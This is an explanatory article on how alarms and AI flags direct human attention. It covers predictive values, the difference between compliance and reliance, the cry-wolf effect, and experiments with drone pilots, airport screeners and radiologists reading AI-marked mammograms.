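# How automated flags direct human attention, and why people discount good model recommendations

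## What a recommendation flag is and how people can respond to it

A flag is a mark, alert or label that decision-support software uses to single out a case, a region or an action for a person's attention. In breast screening, a program examines a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and draws a box around a patch of tissue that resembles a tumour. The radiologist looks at the marked image and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Other flags include alerts on a hospital screen, bug reports from an AI code reviewer and the words "high risk" beside a defendant's name at a bail hearing. An unflagged case is one that the software has examined and left unmarked.

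In a final order in the Federal Register (2020), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a class of software that serves to "direct the clinicians' attention to portions of a radiology image". Software that reorders the reading queue or helps to make the diagnosis falls under other rules. By this definition, the box only draws attention. In use, it also carries information, since tissue inside a box is more likely to be cancerous than tissue outside one. It suggests a default action, because a radiologist who does nothing about a box has in effect overruled it. It can also change who takes the blame if the patient later turns out to be ill.

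Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how much the blame shifts. In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 lay people hypothetical malpractice suits, including one in which a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. A follow-up with 282 participants, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, kept the flag and the error the same and changed only when the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 75% of the mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read it once, after the flag, against 53% for one who read it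 both before and after. Participants in these studies responded to written vignettes, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Still, radiologists who expect such reactions have a reason to act on a flag they believe to be false.

### Why most flags can be false while silence is nearly always right

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 are ill. It flags 40 of the ill and, by mistake, 398 of the healthy.

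| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (hits) | 398 (false alarms) | 438 |
| Unflagged | 10 (misses) | 9,552 | 9,562 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

A hit is a flag on a case where something is wrong, a false alarm is a flag on a case where nothing is wrong, and a miss is a case where something is wrong but there is no flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases where something is wrong, here 40 ill people out of 438 flagged, or 9.1%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases where nothing is wrong, here 9,552 out of 9,562, or 99.9%.

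This is a fairly good system. It catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags only 4% of the healthy. Most of its flags are false because the healthy outnumber the ill by 199 to 1, so that 4% of the large group comes to far more people than 80% of the small one. In general:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all cases in which something is wrong, here 0.5%. If it were 10% and the system stayed the same, the PPV would rise to 69%, and the share of unflagged people who are ill would rise to 2.3%. In a laboratory test where half the cases are ill, the PPV would be 95%. A radiologist who learned to trust the system in that test would find that a much larger share of its flags are false in the clinic.

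People find it hard to judge how likely a flag is to be right, and many trust it too much. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example in which mammography detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that figure often give the 80% instead, a mistake psychologists call base rate neglect.

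Whether a person should act on a 9.1% chance of illness depends on how harmful the two possible errors are. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) starts from the standard rule, which is to act when the probability that something is wrong exceeds c / (c + m), where c is the harm of acting needlessly and m is the harm of failing to act when action was needed. If a missed illness is five times as bad as a needless test, the threshold is one in six, or 16.7%, and someone with only the flag to go on should not follow it up. If a missed illness is twenty times as bad, the threshold drops to 4.8%, and that person should follow up every flag, even though nine in ten are false. For the system in the table, following up a flag is justified once a missed illness is more than about ten times as bad as a needless test. For an unflagged person,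 testing is justified only when a missed illness is more than about 955 times as bad.

So readers can reasonably dismiss some flags and relax somewhat when the system flags nothing, but only within limits. Looking again at a boxed patch of tissue is far less of a burden than recalling the patient, so a flag can justify a second look even when it doesn't justify a test. The ten people the system missed are all among the unflagged, so a reader who stops looking there loses the chance to find them, which is much of the reason for having a human reader.

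Like the mock jurors, McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra personal penalty, d, for an error that goes against the recommendation. In their model, this lowers the threshold for acting on a flag to c / (c + m + d). If a needless test counts as one unit of harm, a missed illness as five, and missing it against a flag as another six for the doctor, through lawsuits, audits or regret, the threshold falls from 16.7% to 8.3%. A doctor who thinks the patient has a 9.1% chance of being ill now orders the test, though her estimate of the risk has not changed. The model is theoretical, and the six units are only an illustration, but it explains how a flag can change a decision without persuading anyone. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers withhold the recommendation in some borderline cases, so that the person's own knowledge counts for more.

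### Acting on flags and relaxing after silence

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish between compliance and reliance on silence. Compliance is acting on a flag when one appears. Reliance on silence, which papers in this tradition simply call "reliance", is relaxing one's own checking because no flag has appeared. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) raised the possibility that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and Meyer later built a general analysis around the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

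The arithmetic above shows what each response should depend on. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler write in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend on the PPV and not the NPV, while reliance on silence should depend only on the NPV. Hospital staff who hear nothing but false alarms have good reason to answer them slowly, but that alone doesn't justify doubting the system when it is quiet. Ideal users would meet this standard, but experiments with alarms find that real users depart from it.

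Either response can go too far. Automation bias means relying on automated advice, or on the absence of it, without enough checking. The FDA guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her to. It also warns that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is little time to consider anything else.

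By contrast, a person discounts a recommendation when they give it less weight than its accuracy warrants. In the screening example, a flag should raise the estimated chance of illness from 0.5% to 9.1%. Someone who raises their estimate only to 2% has discounted the flag, while someone who raises it to 80% has neglected the base rate. A doctor who raises her estimate to 9.1% but doesn't order a test because the test is dangerous has not discounted the flag, although her decision looks the same as that of a doctor who has. The final decision is therefore poor evidence of discounting. In some experiments, researchers instead ask people for probabilities before and after the advice and use a belief-updating formula to calculate how much their estimates should have changed.

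### When person and model disagree

Much of the newer research on people and AI uses "reliance" more broadly, to mean following a system's advice, whether that advice is a flag or a clean result. Appropriate reliance then means following each piece of advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition but notes that researchers have not settled on one.

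Appropriate reliance is hard to measure. Suppose a radiologist never looks at the model's output and gets 80% of cases right, whether the model is right or wrong. Her decisions will match 80% of the model's correct recommendations and differ from 80% of its wrong ones. By a simple tally, she shows excellent appropriate reliance even though she never relied on the model.

The trouble comes from the cases where person and model would have agreed anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer once alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. They discard every case in which the first answer already matched the advice. If a radiologist has spotted a tumour and the box then lands on it, her decision to recall the woman is equally compatible with total dependence on the system and total indifference to it. In a yes-or-no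 decision, disagreement means that exactly one party is right, and four outcomes remain:

| | Person takes the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong at first | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong, person right at first | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two percentages summarise the table: how often people switch when the model is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when the model is wrong and they were right. The radiologist who ignores the screen scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second because she never changes her answer.

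Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw only the model's verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, participants accepted wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as right advice, and a general reluctance to change their minds would produce the same numbers. Such reluctance did not hurt accuracy here, because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the model, which was usually 86% accurate, was wrong on half of them, while participants working alone were right 55.5% of the time.

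The balance of errors was different in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Participants who saw advice without explanations followed it in 69.9% of trials when it was correct, but overrode it in only 40.0% when it was incorrect. People can evidently reject good advice and follow bad advice in the same experiment, and a single rate of "following the AI" would hide both errors.

Researchers are split between the stricter four-outcome scheme and the simpler tally. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used each method and two that took another approach. The four-outcome scheme requires a first answer given without the model's help. If the mammogram opens with the box already on it, there is no such answer, so researchers have to compare aided readers with unaided ones or track readers' eye movements.

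A deeper objection to grading people case by case is that the grader uses an answer the person didn't have. Schemmer and colleagues accept that some errors follow a pattern a person could learn to recognise and others are random. Where all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. They cite an earlier example of a machine that is right 99% of the time working with a human who is right half the time. The human should always defer, but case-by-case grading may count that sensible policy as over-reliance in the one case in a hundred where the machine is wrong.

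### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance, in the broad sense, is behaviour that an observer can record. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

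People's stated trust in an AI only partly predicts whether they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Participants who reported less trust also made somewhat more use of the underlying evidence. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Low trust may do more good than harm when it leads people to check the AI's claims.

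A person's prior view of a model is what they believe about its reliability before seeing its advice on the case at hand. Trust calibration is how closely that belief matches the model's actual reliability. A single reliability figure is often misleading. The screening system in the example is right for 95.9% of people, but it is right 9.1% of the time when it flags someone and 99.9% of the time when it doesn't, so a user needs at least two beliefs about its reliability. Even a user with perfectly calibrated trust may not rely on the system appropriately. A radiologist who knows that 9.1% of flags are right still has to work out which ones, which requires her training and a willingness to examine the image.

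We can calculate how much a flag, or the absence of one, is worth, but we have to observe how people respond to either. Two questions are open. The first is whether flags lead people to problems they would have overlooked, and whether people then search less carefully wherever the system has flagged nothing. The second is why people discount good advice. They may underestimate the model or overestimate themselves. Both lead them to reject the advice, but evidence of the model's accuracy addresses only their doubt about the model.

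## Alarm experiments: how false alarms and misses change attention

An alarm, the simplest kind of flag, is a tone or light that comes on when a reading leaves its normal range. In a laboratory, researchers can set how often an alarm sounds falsely and how often it misses a real problem, then record what people look at and how fast they respond. This lets them separate the effects of the two errors, which usually occur together in working systems.

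### Why the two errors should do different damage

Take a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an aircraft's engine. When the light comes on, the pilot faces the same choice as a doctor with a flagged patient, where c is the harm of acting needlessly and m the harm of failing to act. While the light is off, she has to decide whether to keep an eye on the engine readings herself, at a cost k, in case there is ice after all (a chance of 1 − NPV). If a look would reveal any ice, an ideal pilot would follow two rules:

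- Act on the light when PPV > c / (c + m).
- Check the readings while the light is off when 1 − NPV > k / m.

Each rule uses only one of the two predictive values, so Meyer's argument implies that false alarms and misses should affect pilots differently. False alarms lower the PPV, which should make pilots slower to answer the light but shouldn't make them watch the readings while it is off. Misses lower the NPV, which should make pilots look at the readings more, at the expense of other work, but they should still respond at once when the light comes on.

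Designers can rarely reduce false alarms and misses at the same time. Lowering an alarm's threshold leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. Most designers choose a low threshold because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but that assumption doesn't account for how false alarms affect the person who hears them.

### Simulated drone flights

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested the prediction on 39 student pilots, who each flew a simulated drone through nine legs of a mission. The pilots flew to assigned targets and used a camera there to answer questions, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, they searched the camera image for small camouflaged targets. They also had to watch gauges and report system failures, of which there were ten.

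One group watched the gauges unaided. The other three had an alarm that sounded when a system failed. The alarm was perfect for one of these groups and 60% reliable for the other two. The false-alarm-prone version produced three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone version produced three misses and one false alarm. The researchers told pilots whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which error would be more common, but not how often it would be wrong. They also tracked the pilots' eyes.

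| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the gauges (quiet periods) | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time spent on the camera image (quiet periods) | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges (busy periods) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected (busy periods) | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

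Pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent more than three times as much of their time looking at the gauges as pilots with the perfect alarm, and more than pilots with no alarm. This left them less time for the camera image. When their alarm sounded, they looked at the gauges within about four seconds. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone version took 16 seconds to look, nearly as long as pilots with no alarm took to notice a failure, and then studied the gauges for about seven more seconds before reporting anything.

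All of that fits Meyer's prediction, but one result doesn't. The false-alarm-prone alarm missed only one failure in ten, so its users could have mostly left the gauges alone while it was quiet, yet they looked at the gauges about as much as the unaided pilots did. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the alarm in general, even when it was silent.

When pilots were busy, both imperfect alarms were worse than none. Wickens and colleagues estimate that such aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability, and both alarms were less reliable than that. In quiet periods, every group found every failure, and any alarm made them faster. The numbers are rough because each group had at most about ten pilots and each pilot encountered only a few alarm errors. The difference between the two imperfect alarms in how long pilots spent on the camera image was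 only marginally significant.

### Do false alarms also spoil the silence?

Two earlier drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, suggested the same spillover but produced too little data to confirm it. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore designed a task with many more errors for *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

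The false-alarm-prone version sounded on all 40 failures and on 32 of the 40 normal trials, so its PPV was 56% and there was never a failure when it was silent. The miss-prone version sounded on only eight of the 40 failures and on none of the normal trials, so its alarms were always correct and its NPV was 56%. By Meyer's rules, students with the false-alarm-prone version should have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded.

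In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance on silence. Steering error in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm, averaged 243 in the false-alarm-prone group and 182 in the miss-prone group, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 131 or less in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. The false-alarm-prone group took 1.69 seconds to answer true alarms, compared with 0.37 seconds for the miss-prone group and 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm.

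The early glances in the steering experiment may also have been preparation. In the false-alarm-prone group, the alarm sounded on 72 of 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds in, so students who glanced at the gauge early may have been getting ready for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues considered this and objected that prepared students should have answered faster, whereas this group was the slowest. The objection has some force, although the students might have been even slower without the early glance.

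In Rice (2009), *Examining Single- and Multiple-Process Theories of Trust in Automation*, participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms sharply reduced compliance with the aid's alarms and somewhat reduced reliance on its silence, while misses sharply reduced reliance and somewhat reduced compliance. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four theories of trust on a similar task and concluded that only a theory with more than one process could explain the results.

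In most of these experiments, at least one kind of message was always right in some conditions, which may have made the contrast between alarm and silence unusually clear. Wiczorek and colleagues tested cues that were sometimes wrong in both directions. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each image, a red cue meant the target was present, and a green cue meant it was absent. For two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time, while the green cue was right either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other two, the green cue was right 90% of the time and the red cue's accuracy varied.

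To measure compliance and reliance, the researchers compared how readily students reported a target with and without a cue. Students complied with the red cue about as readily whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. But they relied on the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time and showed no reliance on it when the red cue was right 75% of the time, even though the green cue was equally accurate in both cases.

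The same students also gave the cues too little weight. On a standard measure of how well someone separates targets from non-targets, a person who blindly followed the better cues would have scored 3.03. Students who had those cues and could also judge for themselves scored 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second. They discounted the cues even though they had no expert pride at stake and got feedback after every trial.

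### Why the two responses are linked

As Meyer argued, false alarms mainly weaken people's response to an alarm, and misses mainly weaken their trust in its silence. Some of the effect, mostly from false alarms, also spreads to the other response. These results fit neither a single level of trust, which would make either error weaken both responses equally, nor two unconnected levels, which would keep false alarms from affecting how people treat silence. Dixon and colleagues cautioned that their data couldn't rule out a single process, since they found only a one-way difference. Rice found that each kind of error had a larger effect on a different response, which makes a single process harder to defend.

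One explanation for the spread is that false alarms are easier to notice. A person who answers a false alarm sees at once that nothing is wrong, but a miss may never be discovered. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which misses and false alarms that were both easy to spot had similar effects on trust, as this explanation would predict. But Wiczorek and colleagues made the two equally visible, by showing students a coloured cue on every trial and giving feedback afterwards, and the asymmetry remained. Because the cue appeared on every trial, their experiment also weakens a second explanation, that systems prone to false alarms interrupt people more often.

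Wiczorek and colleagues suggested instead that people fear missing a problem more than responding needlessly, so when they lose any confidence in an alarm system, they first stop relying on its silence. They cite Gérard and Manzey (2010), who found that compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of alarms that were true (PPV) dropped from 90% to 70%, and that reliance on silence fell by a similar amount when the share of silences that were correct dropped only from 98% to 93%. This is weaker evidence of a special fear of misses than it seems, because alarms became wrong three times as often and silences three and a half times as often. People who judged each message by how often it was wrong would have reacted about equally to both changes.

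People may also treat false alarms as evidence that the sensor is poor. In the digit task, this inference was partly sound, because the version with more false alarms was the poorer detector overall, even though its green cue was no worse. The inference is mistaken when false alarms come from a low threshold, which also makes misses rarer and silence more trustworthy.

An experiment on cockpit traffic displays suggests that a lower alarm threshold can help people despite the extra false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. Misses and false alarms were equally common for one group of 12, while a lower threshold gave another 12 four false alarms for every miss. With the simple on-off alert, the lower threshold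 reduced the share of alarms that were true only from 78% to 72% and raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. The second group kept the cursor on target better and were far better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, although in some conditions they responded about a second more slowly. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement. They endorsed a moderately low threshold but warned against assuming the same benefit where most alarms are false.

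### The cry-wolf effect, and when ignoring alarms is rational

People who have heard many false alarms often respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowly when only 25% were. In experiments by Bliss and colleagues (1995), most participants answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. About a tenth answered all the alarms or none.

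Yet someone who can't check whether alarms are true does better by answering all or none of them than by matching the share they answer to the share that are true. Suppose 30 of every 100 alarms are true, a needless response does one unit of harm, and a missed problem does five. Answering every alarm does 70 units of harm, and ignoring every alarm does 150. Answering 30 at random does 126, because on average it wastes 21 responses and misses 21 problems. If the two errors are equally harmful, the totals are 70, 30 and 42. Matching always falls between the two simple policies, so one of them always beats it. A person who ignores every alarm in the second case is therefore behaving rationally.

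Being able to check an alarm can change which response is best. If one alarm in ten is true and the harms are again one and five units, answering an alarm causes 0.9 units of harm on average and ignoring it causes 0.5. A check that settles the matter is better than either if the checking itself causes less than 0.5 units of harm. Ignoring alarms because they are often false is therefore hard to justify when the person can easily look at the underlying data.

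Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in total and varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the underlying data and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left a significant number of alarms unanswered. Access to the data dramatically reduced this cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, which suggests that participants still found checking worthwhile. Workload from other tasks did make a difference, which is consistent with busy people having less time to check.

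Checking helps only if the person can tell from the raw data whether the alarm is true. In Huegli (2021), *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, airport screeners searched X-ray images of bags with the help of an automated explosives detector. When the detector had a false-alarm rate of 20% and only 30% of its alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on hard-to-see explosives. The low PPV did not justify this, because a second inspection takes a few minutes and a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people, so a 30% chance of a bomb is far more than enough reason to inspect a bag again. The screeners probably trusted their own reading of the images, even though they needed the detector for exactly these hard-to-see explosives.

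### Alarms with graded levels

One remedy for the damage false alarms do is a graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm. Instead of being on or off, it has several levels that show how likely a problem is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, used four levels in simulated subway security: "danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe". In principle, people can respond to strong warnings at once and leave weak ones for later.

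Wickens and Colcombe tested this in their cockpit experiments by adding an amber "maybe" level for aircraft close to the three-mile limit that defined a conflict. It brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots steered slightly worse with the graded alert. They responded faster with it when steering was easy but slower when steering was difficult, perhaps because a third level takes more thought. Wickens and Colcombe note that earlier studies had found benefits, with one reporting better detection when the other task was hard and another reporting more accurate visual search.

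The event counts in the cockpit experiments suggest a reason for the poor result. In the second experiment, 72% of the simple alarms were true. With three levels, 71% of the strongest alarms and 50% of the "maybe" alarms were true, so the extra level gave pilots a new group of warnings that were right only half the time, without making the strong ones more trustworthy. In the first experiment, the strongest alarms were only slightly more reliable than the simple ones (81% true against 78%). These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a graded alarm whose top level is nearly always right, which is the kind that should help most.

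### From students to professionals

These laboratory studies assigned students to alarms at random, so the alarm's errors must have caused the differences in where they looked and how fast they answered. The effects may differ in size in workplaces. Failures occurred in half of the gauge trials, but they are rare in most workplaces. The students had about an hour to learn how the alarm behaved, their mistakes would not hurt anyone, and in busy periods the alarm was often their first sign of trouble.

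Air traffic controllers, by contrast, watch the aircraft continuously. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 real alerts of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered ones were true or that responses were slower. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert went off, so an unanswered alert in this setting may simply mean that the controller correctly judged that no response was needed. The study could not assign false-alarm rates at random, so other differences between centres may have hidden a modest effect. Controllers did rely more on the system, and comply less with its alerts, when the flight paths were hard to visualise.

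The finding may not extend to much worse systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African control system in which experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. With a PPV below 1%, even a controller with a clear view of the traffic has little reason to look up when an alert sounds.

A recent experiment with professionals suggests a kind of harm that neither predictive value measures. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested working airport screeners on realistic X-ray images and included 99 of them in the analysis. A simulated explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas. It framed 48 of 64 bombs correctly and produced 32 wrong alarms, so 60% of its alarms were right in every group. The groups differed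 only in where the wrong alarms fell. For one group they all fell on harmless bags, for another on bags that held a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and for a third on an equal mix of the two.

When a bag contained a knife, screeners missed it more often if the detector's frame was in the wrong part of the bag. The detector was built to find explosives, so the absence of a frame elsewhere in the bag gave no information about knives. The misplaced frame interfered with the search even among trained screeners who knew this could happen.

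## Marked mammograms: where radiologists look when AI flags a region or stays silent

Like the airport screeners with their misplaced frames, a radiologist reading a marked mammogram may miss a cancer outside the box. Radiologists also miss cancers on unmarked mammograms. According to Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), screening in the Dutch programme fails to detect about one in four breast cancers. Some of these tumours are not yet visible on the X-ray, but when experts review the earlier images of women diagnosed between screening rounds, they class roughly 14% to 35% of the cancers as missed. By recording where radiologists look, researchers can study how such misses happen and whether AI marks prevent or cause them.

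### Three ways to miss a lesion

An eye tracker shines infrared light at a reader's eyes and uses the reflections to work out which point on the screen the reader is looking at. Eyes move in jumps, and researchers call the pauses between jumps fixations. Kundel and Nodine used such recordings to study how radiologists miss nodules, which are small growths, on chest X-rays. Their scheme, which *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes, sorts misses by what the eyes did:

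- In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the lesion.
- In a recognition error, she looks at it briefly but does not pick it out from the tissue around it.
- In a decision error, she looks at it long enough to recognise it but judges it harmless.

Kundel and Nodine set the boundary between recognition errors and decision errors at 600 milliseconds of looking. By that measure, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, other researchers have traditionally thought the three types were about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung.

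A well-placed mark can prevent a search error by drawing the radiologist's eyes to the lesion, and a recognition error by keeping them there. It can prevent a decision error only by changing her mind. The absence of a mark can contribute to these errors if she searches less or dismisses something she has seen.

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* notes that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time limit may put misses in the wrong group. A radiologist can also stare at a tumour for two seconds without recognising it, and the method would count that as a decision error.

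### What older software had suggested

Before the current AI systems, many radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram. Most of its marks were false, and in one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of them. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases with the software and 32% without it, but they also recalled more of the healthy women (24% against 17%). *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a much larger 2015 study, of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, as one of the most comprehensive retrospective studies of CAD. That study found no benefit and a significant loss of sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch.

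Two eye-tracking studies cited by Gommers offered a possible reason. Drew and colleagues found that people using CAD searched less of the image. Klein and colleagues found that people using it moved their eyes less and finished sooner, although they performed better. These studies involved older software or people who were not radiologists, so it remained unclear whether screening radiologists would react to modern AI the same way.

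### More time on the lesion, less on the rest of the breast

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 Dutch screening radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Each radiologist read the full set without AI, then again with it at least 52 days later. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100 and used the highest score to assign the examination to a risk category. Radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened a case, but had to click a button to see the marked regions.

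| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cancers recalled (sensitivity) | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time until first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The differences in AUC, time on the lesion and area covered were statistically significant, and the other four differences were not. The coverage figures are low partly because the researchers counted only a small circle around each fixation, and the large screen showed four images at once.

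The AI seems to have helped most with cancers that radiologists would otherwise have barely looked at. They missed 165 cancers in 900 readings without it and 115 with it. Going by Gommers's percentages, search errors fell from about 21 to 10 and recognition errors from about 50 to 24, while decision errors fell only from about 94 to 81. The change in the mix of errors was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if marks are better at helping radiologists notice a lesion than at changing their minds about one they think is harmless.

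Radiologists did not look at the lesion any sooner with the AI. Gommers and colleagues think this is because they began with their usual search and clicked to see the AI's marks later. Radiologists looked at 7.5% of the breast area before clicking and 4.7% afterwards.

The average reading time combines two opposite changes. Radiologists spent 20.1 seconds instead of 25.1 on examinations the AI rated as low risk, and 47.2 seconds instead of 36.7 on those it rated as medium-high risk. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that low scores probably reassured radiologists, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. Most women in a real screening programme are at low risk, so AI could save more time there, but that can only be tested in practice.

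The AI rated 47 examinations as low risk, and none of those women had cancer, so relying on that rating was safe in this experiment. Radiologists cleared these examinations correctly in 98.2% of readings with the AI, up from 93.8% without it. Gommers and colleagues describe the narrower search as more efficient, and on these cases it was, but they warn that it could lead radiologists to miss cancers the AI has not detected. They could not measure this risk because the low-risk group included no cancers.

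A few cases suggest this. The AI rated four cancers as only intermediate risk, and radiologists recalled those women in 19 of 48 readings with the AI, compared with 22 of 48 without it. One of them, a 50-year-old with an ill-defined mass, was recalled by eight of the 12 radiologists when they read alone and by four when they could see the AI's rating. Recalls rose for a healthy 59-year-old whom the AI rated as medium-high risk, from six without the AI to ten with it. These cases involve very few women, and Gommers and colleagues chose the two individual cases to illustrate changes in recall.

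The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, higher than that of the radiologists who used it. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, wrote in an editorial that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). The radiologists would have ranked the cases better by copying the AI's scores, so they discounted its advice even as they let it narrow their search. The researchers gave them no feedback, so they couldn't know how accurate the AI was on these cases.

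### When the AI misses the cancer

For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) built a test set with many AI errors. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The AI marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 healthy women, it put false marks on the images of 14 and correctly left six unmarked.

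When readers used the AI, their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%, equivalent to recalling five or six of the women instead of ten. On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, equivalent to clearing five or six of the healthy women instead of three. Recalls of these healthy women fell even though one would expect false marks to increase them.

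Readers' eye movements also differed slightly with the AI. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. These figures come from the researchers' abstract, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the fixation durations for the missed cancers instead. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the researchers found no change in fixations where the AI's marks were correct.

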